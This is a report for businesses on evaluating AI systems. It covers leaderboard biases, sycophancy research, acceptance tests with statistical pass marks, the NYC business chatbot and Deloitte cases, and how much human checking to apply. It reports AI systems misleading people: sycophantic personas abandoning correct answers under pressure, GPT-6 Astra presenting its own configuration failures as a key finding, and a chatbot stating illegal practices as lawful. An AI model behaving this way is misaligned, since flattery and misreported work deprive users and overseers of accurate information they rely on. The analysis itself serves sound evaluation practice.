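| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place on the leaderboard before controls for answer length and formatting. With both controls, they ranked fourth, eleventh and eighteenth, so a buyer who treated them as equals would have been relying partly on the length and formatting of their answers.

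Scale AI found a similar preference for longer answers a year later. Answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. People also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, which is similar to how Tan and colleagues' participants found delayed answers more thoughtful.

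LMSYS acknowledged that style control has limits. A long answer may win because it includes a useful explanation, in which case the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. The data came from ordinary use, so they can't show how much of the effect of length is due to length itself. The 2024 version also didn't adjust for tone. Arena later added a control for sentiment, with the same warning that a positive tone may go together with better answers. A style-controlled score still measures approval, since an error that voters don't notice doesn't lower a model's score with or without style control.

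Arena still uses style control, but not on every leaderboard. In August 2025 it switched its search leaderboard back to the plain Bradley-Terry model while it studied how style affects search answers. In May 2026 it added terms for two further biases found in a new set of votes, one towards the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. A buyer comparing two scores should therefore check that they come from the same table and method.

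### Llama 4 Maverick

A leaderboard can also mislead when the ranked model differs from the one buyers can get. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with an announcement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that many people assumed it was the public release, then noticed that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers.

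LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. In a statement that Willison quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

Meta replied that it was experimenting with several versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. The article adds that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model experimental but had not said that its score did not apply to the version it released for free. *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings* reports that when LMArena ranked the released version, it came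 well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A firm that chose Maverick because of the 1417 score would have been relying on a rating of an experimental version it could not get. The votes were genuine, and that version may well have been more enjoyable to talk to.

LMSYS (2024) already limited the public leaderboard to models available to outsiders. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), are stricter. A developer that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. The model must be available to the public within two weeks of the score, and Arena removes it from the leaderboard if the released version differs. Scores based on pre-release votes remain "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

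Developers may still test several variants in private and release whichever they prefer. Arena has defended this practice by saying that the same rules apply to every developer. The practice can make a model look better than it is in two ways. If a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 8 points, the highest score will be about 12 points too high by luck alone, which is more than the current gap between first and second place. Fresh votes after the release should correct that error. But a developer who keeps picking the best-liked variant also ends up with a model selected for being liked, and fresh votes won't correct that.

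The rules also let the developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. A vendor that builds a customs product on the same model will write different instructions, which can change how often the product is right and how much people like it.

### One model with four sets of instructions

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the effect of such instructions by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. They were studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them and avoid challenging them. The objective persona was to put accuracy first, point out faulty reasoning and hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The soft-sycophantic persona was to start with agreement and raise concerns gently. The hard-sycophantic persona was to agree even against the facts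 and back down whenever the user objected. The baseline persona had no added instructions.

All four personas had similar general knowledge, each answering 53% or 54% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Naveed and Fain then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and followed each answer with repeated messages arguing for a wrong one. They also had the personas judge personal conflicts, each described once from each side, and counted how often a persona told both parties that they were not to blame.

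| Persona | Right on neutral questions | Right after repeated pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The 8.7% mostly reflects the model following its instructions to give way. The baseline's 59.6% is more relevant to buyers because that persona had not been told to please anyone. The pressure was also unusually persistent. In two milder tests, where a user suggested a wrong answer or only asked whether the model was sure, the personas wrongly changed an answer 3% to 15% of the time.

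In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three proposals with one of four AI personas. The proposals were stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants then rated the AI on five-point scales. The objective persona scored reliably lower than all three others on respect and satisfaction, and reliably lower than the baseline on trust. It averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic persona. For satisfaction it averaged 3.76 and the baseline 4.41, and for trust it averaged 3.73 and the baseline 4.26.

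Neither sycophantic persona scored reliably higher than the baseline on any of these measures. The baseline already took the user's side 71.7% of the time on one survey of opinions, where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain suggest that ordinary training may produce this behaviour, and developers do use people's approval as a training signal.

The ratings also did not predict whether people changed their minds. Participants changed their opinion scores in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between personas. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. The evidence for an overall difference between the four personas was weaker, though. On questions like these, losing confidence could mean that people thought more carefully or just that they had an unpleasant conversation.

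In the second study, 198 other people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each draft alone, asked their assigned persona for feedback at least twice and revised the draft themselves. Another language model graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which persona had helped. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.29 with the baseline, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic one and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. The quality of the final emails did not differ reliably between personas after adjustment for the first drafts. People added about 15 words with the objective persona and 7 with the soft-sycophantic one, but the extra words did not produce better emails.

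This second result is evidence against assuming that the least-liked assistant must be the most useful. The confidence intervals include differences of at most about 0.2 points between the baseline and any other persona, so the choice of persona mattered little on simple emails. It might matter more on harder work, where people depend more on the feedback.

Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between their results an accuracy-approval gap. The accuracy figures come from factual questions with scripted pressure, and the ratings come from discussions with no right answer, so the gap does not show that people preferred wrong answers. The objective persona also differed in manner, with instructions to skip unnecessary praise, point out flaws "even when not asked" and stop once it had made its point. Participants may have disliked the bluntness or brevity more than the disagreement. If so, a more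 tactful version could be as accurate and better liked.

In a pilot, satisfaction scores are most likely to mislead when users dispute the system's answers. A clerk who is sure that tiles attract 6% duty may object when the system correctly answers 16%. The system may score lower on the survey if it politely keeps to 16% than if it switches to 6%, which would satisfy the clerk but leave the importer with the wrong rate.

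### When approval is the right measure

LMArena argues that properly evaluating an AI system meant for people requires learning what they prefer. For some products, preference is most of the evaluation. If a toy shop wants a character that tells bedtime stories, or a hotel wants a warmer welcome message, the firm is paying for the reader's reaction. A story that delights readers can't turn out to be wrong because of a fact they missed, so a blind vote among customers is better evidence than a specialist's opinion of the prose. The voters should resemble those customers, though. Scale AI's users had a median age of 31, and more than half held an advanced or professional degree, so their favourite storyteller may not suit a family with small children.

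Approval matters for factual products too, because staff may ignore accurate output from a tool they dislike. This is called underreliance, and it can waste the whole subscription. But approval can't replace a check of the facts when a wrong answer reads as well as a right one. Many products need both. A holiday firm can let customers choose its chatbot's tone, but their preferences don't show whether its visa information is correct. The firm could first set a minimum for accuracy, then choose the best-liked system among those that meet it.

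### Questions for a pilot survey

A pilot can record errors as well as satisfaction if the survey asks about them separately. The questions below follow from the findings above, though no trial has tested them as a set. Staff could answer them every week:

- How satisfied are you with the system's speed, tone and ease of use?
- How many of its answers did you use, and how many did you check against another source? Which source?
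- How many of the answers you checked were wrong or left out something important?
- How did you discover each error, and had anyone already acted on the answer?
- What would the worst error have cost if nobody had noticed it?
- When you disagreed with the system, did it change its answer, and who turned out to be right?
- How long did you spend checking, correcting and asking again?
- For which tasks would you have been unable to tell that an answer was wrong?

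An error count means little without the number of answers checked. Suppose staff rate system A at 4.6 and find 2 errors in 10 checked answers, while they rate system B at 4.0 and find 6 in 100. B has three times as many reported errors, but only 6% of its checked answers were wrong, compared with 20% of A's. Ten checks are too few to show which system is more accurate, since A's true error rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The buyer should have more of A's answers checked before choosing.

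Staff will tend to check the answers that look odd, so someone who knows the field should also check a random sample, including answers that nobody complained about.

Arena's records contain an example of how a sensible-looking measure can reward mistakes. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that tracks behaviour such as retries and signs of users' disapproval. One score measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well, and one that was right the first time got no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. A buyer who rates a pilot by how quickly the vendor fixes reported errors would likewise give no credit for avoiding them.

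The timing of the survey matters too, because a letter from customs may arrive long after the pilot. Two or three months later, the importer can ask the questions about errors again, this time of the broker and the accounts clerk, who see the consequences. The survey should also include employees who stopped using the system, or the average will come mainly from those who liked it.

The importer can also test whether staff's approval is evidence of accuracy. They can show staff two unlabelled answers for each of several shipments from last year, ask which they would use, and compare the choices with the rates that customs settled. Only pairs with one right answer and one wrong one are informative. If staff choose the right answer in 36 of 40 such pairs, their preferences are a useful guide to accuracy for that kind of question. If they choose it in 21, they are doing hardly better than chance,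 and a score of 4.4 from them is almost no evidence that the duty rates are right.

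## Testing a system on the buyer's own work before purchase

Staff can be happy with a system whose duty rates are often wrong, so the importer needs to compare its rates with the correct ones. The importer can do this with an acceptance test, in which the system must reach a pass mark, set in advance, on the buyer's own tasks before it is bought or deployed.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

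Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute for testing a system on the buyer's own work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. But Hong reports that when Epoch gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%.

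A buyer could copy much of the design. Mantell and Stewart explain that in the October round, each model got about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each of 11 tasks and no human help. The tasks included graphics, short reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and planning experiments. Graders used the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and a model's score was the share it met.

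Even a score of 82% fails by this standard. Hong and colleagues point out that a model may meet the easy requirements and miss the hard ones. They also say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every October task if an employee had submitted it. No model passed a task in November either, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Some of the errors would be easy to miss in a well-written report. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader would have had to check the settings to see that this interesting result was a mistake.

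The October round used only 11 tasks, which leaves a lot of room for luck. If the gap between Fable and Astra varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points. The 95% interval around a 17-point gap would then run from about 0 to 34 points. With a standard deviation of 35 points, it would run from −7 to 41, and Astra could be the better model. Failing every task is not conclusive either, since a model that could meet the standard on a fifth of such tasks would still fail all 11 about 9% of the time.

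Epoch had also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably, so the remaining tasks lean towards work that AI can't yet do. Epoch also set its own standard for judging the work. The results are weak evidence of which model is better at customs work, but they are a reason for buyers not to treat models with equal index scores as interchangeable.

Results vary even more between kinds of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares two benchmarks in which experts judge AI output against a professional's. In February 2026, the best system equalled or beat the professional on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, which are mostly research and writing. The best system scored 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects such as product animations and interior designs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant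 Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 on the same index.

### Seven steps

The procedure below draws on the experiments described so far, though none of them tested the steps together.

| Step | What it guards against | How skipping it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sample real tasks, including rare and unanswerable ones | A few impressive answers raising expectations for everything | Nobody can say why these tasks are in the test |
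| Write reference answers and define serious errors | A good explanation making a wrong answer seem right | Graders call answers "strong" without citing a correct one |
| Fix the pass mark | A likeable system getting a lower bar | The pass mark first appears alongside the results |
| Put all answers into one plain format | Length, headings and gradual display earning marks | Longer answers score higher for the same content |
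| Have specialists grade without knowing the source | False details, a famous name or the label "AI" earning trust | Graders know which answers the favoured vendor supplied |
| Compare with current practice | Smooth output looking good because there is nothing beside it | The results include no figure for staff or the broker |
| Repeat after each model update | An old impression carrying over to a changed system | The version in use is newer than the last test |

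### Tasks and reference answers

The importer could draw 150 shipments at random from last year's entries and add 50 unusual ones, such as returned goods or products that fit two tariff codes. The two groups need separate scores. Suppose the system gets 144 of the 150 right (96%) and 35 of the 50 (70%). Its combined score is 89.5%, but unusual shipments are a quarter of the test. If they make up only 10% of the importer's work, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70%, or about 93%. Because the system gets only 70% of the unusual shipments right, those should still go to the broker.

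The buyer should give the system the papers as they arrived, including duplicates and irrelevant pages. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval supplies only the information a task needs, which makes its tasks tidier than office work, and that removing confidential data can make a task simpler. They also found that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has since passed, so a system with web access can look up what happened. An importer who tests a system on old shipments has the same problem if customs published its rulings, and should turn off web access or choose unpublished cases. The reference answer must also use the rate in force on the shipment date.

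Another ten or so questions should have no answer in the papers, such as what a product is made of when the papers don't list the material. A correct response identifies the missing information. The buyer should also count refusals on answerable questions, because a system that refuses everything could do well on the unanswerable ones.

Someone should write the reference answers before anyone reads the system's answers. The models that Steyvers and colleagues studied gave supporting reasons for both right and wrong choices, and a grader who reads them first may start to doubt the correct answer. The importer already has most of its reference answers, because customs has settled the duty on last year's shipments.

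The buyer also needs to define levels of error severity in advance, with examples. A minor error might be a misspelt product name, a moderate one a wrong rate that costs $200 to correct, and a serious one anything that could bring a penalty or hold a shipment at the port. Omissions also count as errors. If a system gives the correct basic rate on tiles but leaves out an anti-dumping duty (an extra charge on imports sold below their normal price), the bill will be wrong even though the stated rate is accurate.

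### The pass mark and the number of cases

A score of 90 out of 100 randomly chosen cases, like the vendor's figure earlier, is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83% to 94%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate this range, contains every true rate that is close enough to the observed one for chance to explain the difference:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

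Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 100, the part in square brackets is 0.919 ± 0.062 and the divisor is 1.038, which gives the range above. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 84% to 96%. It fails for a perfect score, because 100 right out of 100 gives exactly 100% with no uncertainty, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%.

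The pass mark must therefore be higher than the lowest accuracy the buyer can accept. Suppose the importer needs at least 85% accuracy and sets the pass mark at 90%. The table shows the chance that systems of different quality will pass.

| True accuracy | Chance of getting 45 of 50 right or better | Chance of getting 180 of 200 right or better |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22% | 3% |
| 90% | 62% | 56% |
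| 95% | 96% | Over 99% |

A barely acceptable system passes more than a fifth of the time with 50 test cases but rarely with 200, and a very good system almost always passes with 200. A buyer who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results loses this protection, because it is easy to find reasons to accept 86% from a pleasant system.

Serious errors need a pass mark of their own, since 180 good answers don't make up for a seized shipment. If the true rate of serious errors is r, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test is:

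r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

This approximation is called the rule of three. After 100 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30 serious errors in 1,000 shipments. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the importer would need about 3,000 cases with no serious error, or about 4,740 with one. These figures also assume that graders catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the importer would need about 3,750 cases in which they find none.

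Testing 3,000 cases at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, which few buyers have time for. A buyer who knows the work well can sometimes test fewer. Suppose serious errors can happen only on goods subject to anti-dumping duties, which make up 5% of shipments. If the system handles 150 of these shipments without a serious error, its serious error rate is probably below 2% on them, and so below one in 1,000 across all shipments. A random sample would need 3,000 cases to show the same thing, but the conclusion is wrong if serious errors also happen on other goods. If the buyer can't narrow the test this way, it can't establish that the system is safe enough to run unchecked, and a person has to keep checking the answers that could do serious harm.

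A rule that allows no serious errors can also reject good systems. A system with a true serious-error rate of one in 1,000 would fail a 200-case test about 18% of the time. The buyer could allow a second test on new cases, as long as the original plan includes the rule for second tests.

### Plain answers and blind grading

Before grading, someone who won't be grading the answers copies each one into a standard form. For a question about import duty, the form might have lines for the tariff code, the rate, the reasons, any conditions and any doubt the system expressed. This person leaves out headings, bold type, greetings and repetition, but keeps expressions of doubt, because "6%, but check the date of the tariff" is a different answer from "6%". They must not correct mistakes or drop awkward qualifications, and a second person can check for this by comparing a few forms with the originals.

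LMSYS adjusted statistically for length and formatting after people had voted, but a buyer can remove most of these differences before anyone judges the answers. Each answer should also appear all at once. Visitors to the French comparison site found the same text less complete when it appeared this way than when it appeared gradually, so mixing the two would favour the system whose answers appeared gradually.

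The broker's answers to the same questions go into the pile on identical forms. The specialists then mark all the answers against the reference answers without knowing which came from a broker, an AI system or a particular vendor. Afterwards they can guess the source of each answer. If they guess right much more often than chance, the forms still contain clues, and the buyer should be wary of small differences in marks.

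Specialists can disagree, as Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators did over a train timetable, so it helps if two of them mark the same 30 answers separately before the main grading. If they often disagree about what is serious, the definitions need more work. Using the AI system itself as the grader would be cheaper but risky, since Hong reports that the models in Epoch's test rated their own output above better human work.

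Checking answers in plain form tests whether they are right, but staff will use the system with its ordinary layout. A clear table can help a clerk find the rate, so the importer may want a separate trial of how quickly and accurately staff work with that layout. The importer should keep the two results separate, because combining them could again let a pleasant layout make up for wrong rates.

### Current practice

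A system that is right 88% of the time is less accurate than a broker who is right 96% of the time, but it is a large improvement if the importer now relies on a clerk's guesses. Comparing the system with the broker works best when both handle the same cases, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't help to show which is better. If only the broker is right on 12 of 100 shipments and only the system is right on 4, the broker is 8 points ahead. But if the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among those 16 shipments would still happen about 8% of the time, so the importer should test more cases before paying extra for the broker.

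By testing a system on their own work, buyers can avoid a weakness in published comparisons with professionals. Brand and Burnham say little is known about how GDPval's experts compared the work, including whether they judged it as a paying customer would or by superficial features. They also count ties with wins, because a professional's work may leave little room for improvement. Of the 74% on GDPval, 60 points were wins and 14 were ties. A buyer should decide before the test whether a tie is enough, based on how much cheaper or faster the system is.

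### Repeating the test

After an update, the importer can rerun the same cases and check which answers changed, as well as the total score. A system may still get 180 of 200 right after getting 10 cases wrong that it used to get right and 10 right that it used to get wrong. If the 10 new errors all involve returned goods, staff need to know. Each test should also include some new cases, in case the vendor has seen the old ones.

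A system's answers can also vary even when the model has not changed. Suppose a system answers a certain question correctly 70% of the time. A buyer who asks it once will probably get a correct answer, but a buyer who asks it three times will get three correct answers only 34% of the time. Buyers can usually find out whether this is a problem by asking each of 20 or 30 common questions three times, in different words.

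### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City announced a pilot of an AI chatbot that answered business owners' questions about rules and permits on MyCity, a website for city services. *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2023) described it as the first citywide AI chatbot. THE CITY (2024) reported that a press release promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages".

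In March 2024, reporters asked the chatbot ordinary questions about city law. According to some of its answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. The commissioner whose department worked on the tool had said on a panel that the city could not "lose that kind of trust even one time", according to The Markup (2024). A partner at the contractor, Nuvalence, recalled that conversations with the commissioner's team always came back to "How do we get to yes?"

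The city kept the chatbot running. The Markup (2026) reports that the city added warnings, improved some answers and seemed to narrow the questions the tool would take. The New York City government's list of releases shows that the chatbot's model changed to GPT-4 Turbo in May 2024. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general government services.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot still had problems. When auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It fully answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not the same question about a "kid 5 year old". The city's own review listed 48 questions that the chatbot should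 have answered, and it had not answered 23 of them, including who the mayor was.

The technology office disputed the audit and claimed over 95% accuracy. The auditors replied that the office had divided by the number of prompts it recorded instead of the number of questions people asked, and that dividing by questions gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The office's figure also left out responses it had classed as having "Room for Improvement".

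The two sides also read the users' ratings differently. Of the 70 people who clicked thumbs up or thumbs down in July and August 2025, 50 (71%) clicked thumbs down. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, which is close to 50 divided by the roughly 2,200 questions asked. That calculation treats everyone who didn't click as satisfied. Neither figure measures accuracy, and the 71% may be too high because annoyed people may be more likely to click.

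The office said it had tested the chatbot and gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The New York City Comptroller found the summary too short on detail to tell whether the test had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers. The city's next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he would end the chatbot, and by 4 February the city had taken it down. Mamdani put the chatbot's cost at about half a million dollars, while StateScoop reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000.

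A modest test before launch would very probably have found the legal errors. City lawyers could have written answers to 100 questions about common duties, including many where the correct answer was "No, that is illegal", and staff could have put each question to the chatbot in three wordings. With an error rate of only 10%, the chatbot would have had about a 1 in 38,000 chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. At 15 minutes to write each reference answer and four minutes to grade each of the 300 responses, the test would have taken 45 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $6,750, or about 1% of what the foundations cost. Asking each question three ways would also have revealed the inconsistency, and repeating the test after each release would have shown whether the changes helped.

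### Invented references in a government report

Buyers can face the same problem without knowingly buying an AI system. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare-law researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a Sydney law professor on a subject outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

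In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that the work had involved a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that the department licensed and hosted. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Rudge was less reassured. Some of the invented references had each been replaced by several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

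In this case, the useful test is to check the finished report before making the final payment. Looking up all 141 references in the first version in a library catalogue or database would take about 12 hours at five minutes each. At A$60 an hour, that would cost roughly A$700, less than 0.2% of the fee. The corrected version listed 127 references. If all 14 missing ones were invented, which is only a guess, a random check of 20 references from the first version would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

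Looking up a title needs no legal training, but it shows only that the source exists. A real paper may not support the sentence that cites it, so someone who knows the field has to open the sources behind the main conclusions. Checking 30 sources at half an hour each takes 15 hours. The quotation would have been quicker to check, since anyone can search a published judgment for a sentence. The contract can require the consultant to disclose any use of AI and supply a copy of every source quoted, which makes both checks faster.

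### Buyers without specialists

A small importer's clerk can mark 200 duty answers against the settled rates without knowing customs law, and pass only the disputed ones to a broker. If the clerk spends 30 hours preparing and marking the test at $30 an hour, and the broker spends five hours at $150 an hour, the test costs $1,650. On the figures used earlier, a system that is ten points less accurate costs the importer another $20,000 a year.

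The importer can also stop the test early if five or more of the first 20 answers are wrong, because a system that is right 90% of the time would do that badly only about 4% of the time. Stopping early because the first 20 answers were all right is a mistake, since that result is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%.

Letters, contracts and advice have no settled answer to compare with, so a specialist needs to judge them. Ten importers could each contribute 20 past cases through a trade association to create a shared test of 200, and split the specialist's fee. The cases should resemble every member's work, and members would want to see the results for their own kind of goods. Members should also keep the cases secret from vendors and replace some after each use. Public bodies already share vendors' forms through the GovAI Coalition's registry, and could share test questions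 and results in the same way.

An assessor may have a stake in the result. A broker whose work the system would replace has a reason to mark it harshly, and a consultant who earns a commission from the vendor has a reason to be lenient. Blind grading limits both biases if someone else prepares the forms. A retired customs officer or a broker from another region may have less at stake.

Even a $1,650 test may not be worth the money for a $30-a-month subscription. In that case, the importer can use the system only for work that staff can check themselves, such as adding up invoices or drafting letters from facts they supply, and leave the duty rates to the broker.

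## Setting how much human checking a system gets

Once a customs system has passed its acceptance test, the importer has to decide how many of its answers a person will check before anyone acts on them. Checking every answer can use up much of the time the system saves, but errors in unchecked answers get through. A manager who overrates the system will check too few answers and let through more errors than expected.

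### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost:

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Here p is the system's accuracy, d is the share of errors that a checker catches and corrects, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of one check.

Suppose an error in a customs entry costs an importer $400, a checker catches 80% of errors, and each check costs $20. Checking pays when more than 6.25% of entries are wrong, or when accuracy is below 93.75%. A manager who believes the system is 97% accurate expects each $20 check to prevent only $9.60 in losses, and so stops checking. If the true accuracy is 85%, errors cost an average of $60 per unchecked entry. A checked entry costs $32, with $20 for the check and $12 for the errors the checker misses. Skipping the checks therefore costs the importer an extra $28,000 per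 1,000 entries.

Underestimating accuracy is the less costly mistake. A manager who believes the accuracy is 85% when it is 97% wastes $10.40 on each check. A needless check wastes at most its $20 cost, while the loss from skipping checks grows with the error rate and the stakes.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds a similar imbalance in a model where workers choose how long to check. In the example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten minutes to fix, while a missed error takes ten hours to deal with. Suppose the AI gets more than about 8.5% of its drafts wrong. A worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of work per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the missed errors. A worker who overestimates it by a factor of ten loses about 7 minutes.

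A manager may notice the time an AI system saves but not the errors that go uncorrected. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects the figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst would look better in a report of hours saved.

### What fluency does to the decision

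Fluency affects two of the four quantities in the rule. It raises a manager's estimate of p, because smooth answers seem more likely to be right. Later evidence may not fully correct that estimate, since people in Biswas and colleagues' experiment revised their estimates only about half as far as they should have. Fluency may also lower d, because a polished error gives a reviewer less reason to look closely.

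The evidence for the second effect is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes people defer more to a system, but found no study that tested this directly.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the 86 deployed AI systems they studied depended mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). How well human evaluation works varies a great deal.

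Some of the best results from human checking come from medical notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in.

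Experts did worse in *EduPanel* (2026), which asked them to verify an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They also didn't always act on the errors they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. An error that a reviewer notices but leaves in place doesn't count towards d.

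Reviewers can become less careful when a system starts well. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were categories, not prose, so fluency played no part. But a buyer who watches a flawless demonstration and then starts reviewing real output is in much the same position.

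Reviewers often don't know they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Many were highly confident after missing a defect that gave no outward sign. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, but managers probably shouldn't rely on a past visible error to keep staff alert.

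Better displays do not necessarily help reviewers catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Faster checking is still useful because it lowers c. If a check costs $10 instead of $20 and d stays at 80%, checking pays until the system is about 97% accurate.

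With the $400 loss and the $20 check, the value of checking depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Share of errors caught | Checking pays below this accuracy | Net gain per check at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 94.3% | $32.80 |
| 80% | 93.75% | $28.00 |
| 44% | 88.6% | $6.40 |
| 29% | 82.8% | −$2.60 |

In the last row, the check costs more than it saves, but without it the importer still loses $60 per entry. The importer needs a better check or should stop using the system for that work. For example, a clerk who looks up each rate in the official tariff might catch 95% of errors at a cost of $30, for a net gain of $27. Looking up the rates also avoids a problem that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes in medicine, where people defer more to AI output that is harder to verify independently.

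An importer can measure its own d by planting known errors, as the EduPanel researchers did. Someone alters 50 correct entries, mixes them with ordinary work, counts how many the reviewers correct, and removes the errors they miss before they reach customs. If reviewers correct 22 of the 50, their true catch rate is probably between 31% and 58%.

### When the person checking has other priorities

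A manager may require checks that staff have little reason to make. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. If the worker hands it over, and redoes the task after finding an error:

chance of a correct result = AI's accuracy + (1 − AI's accuracy) × share of errors caught × worker's own accuracy

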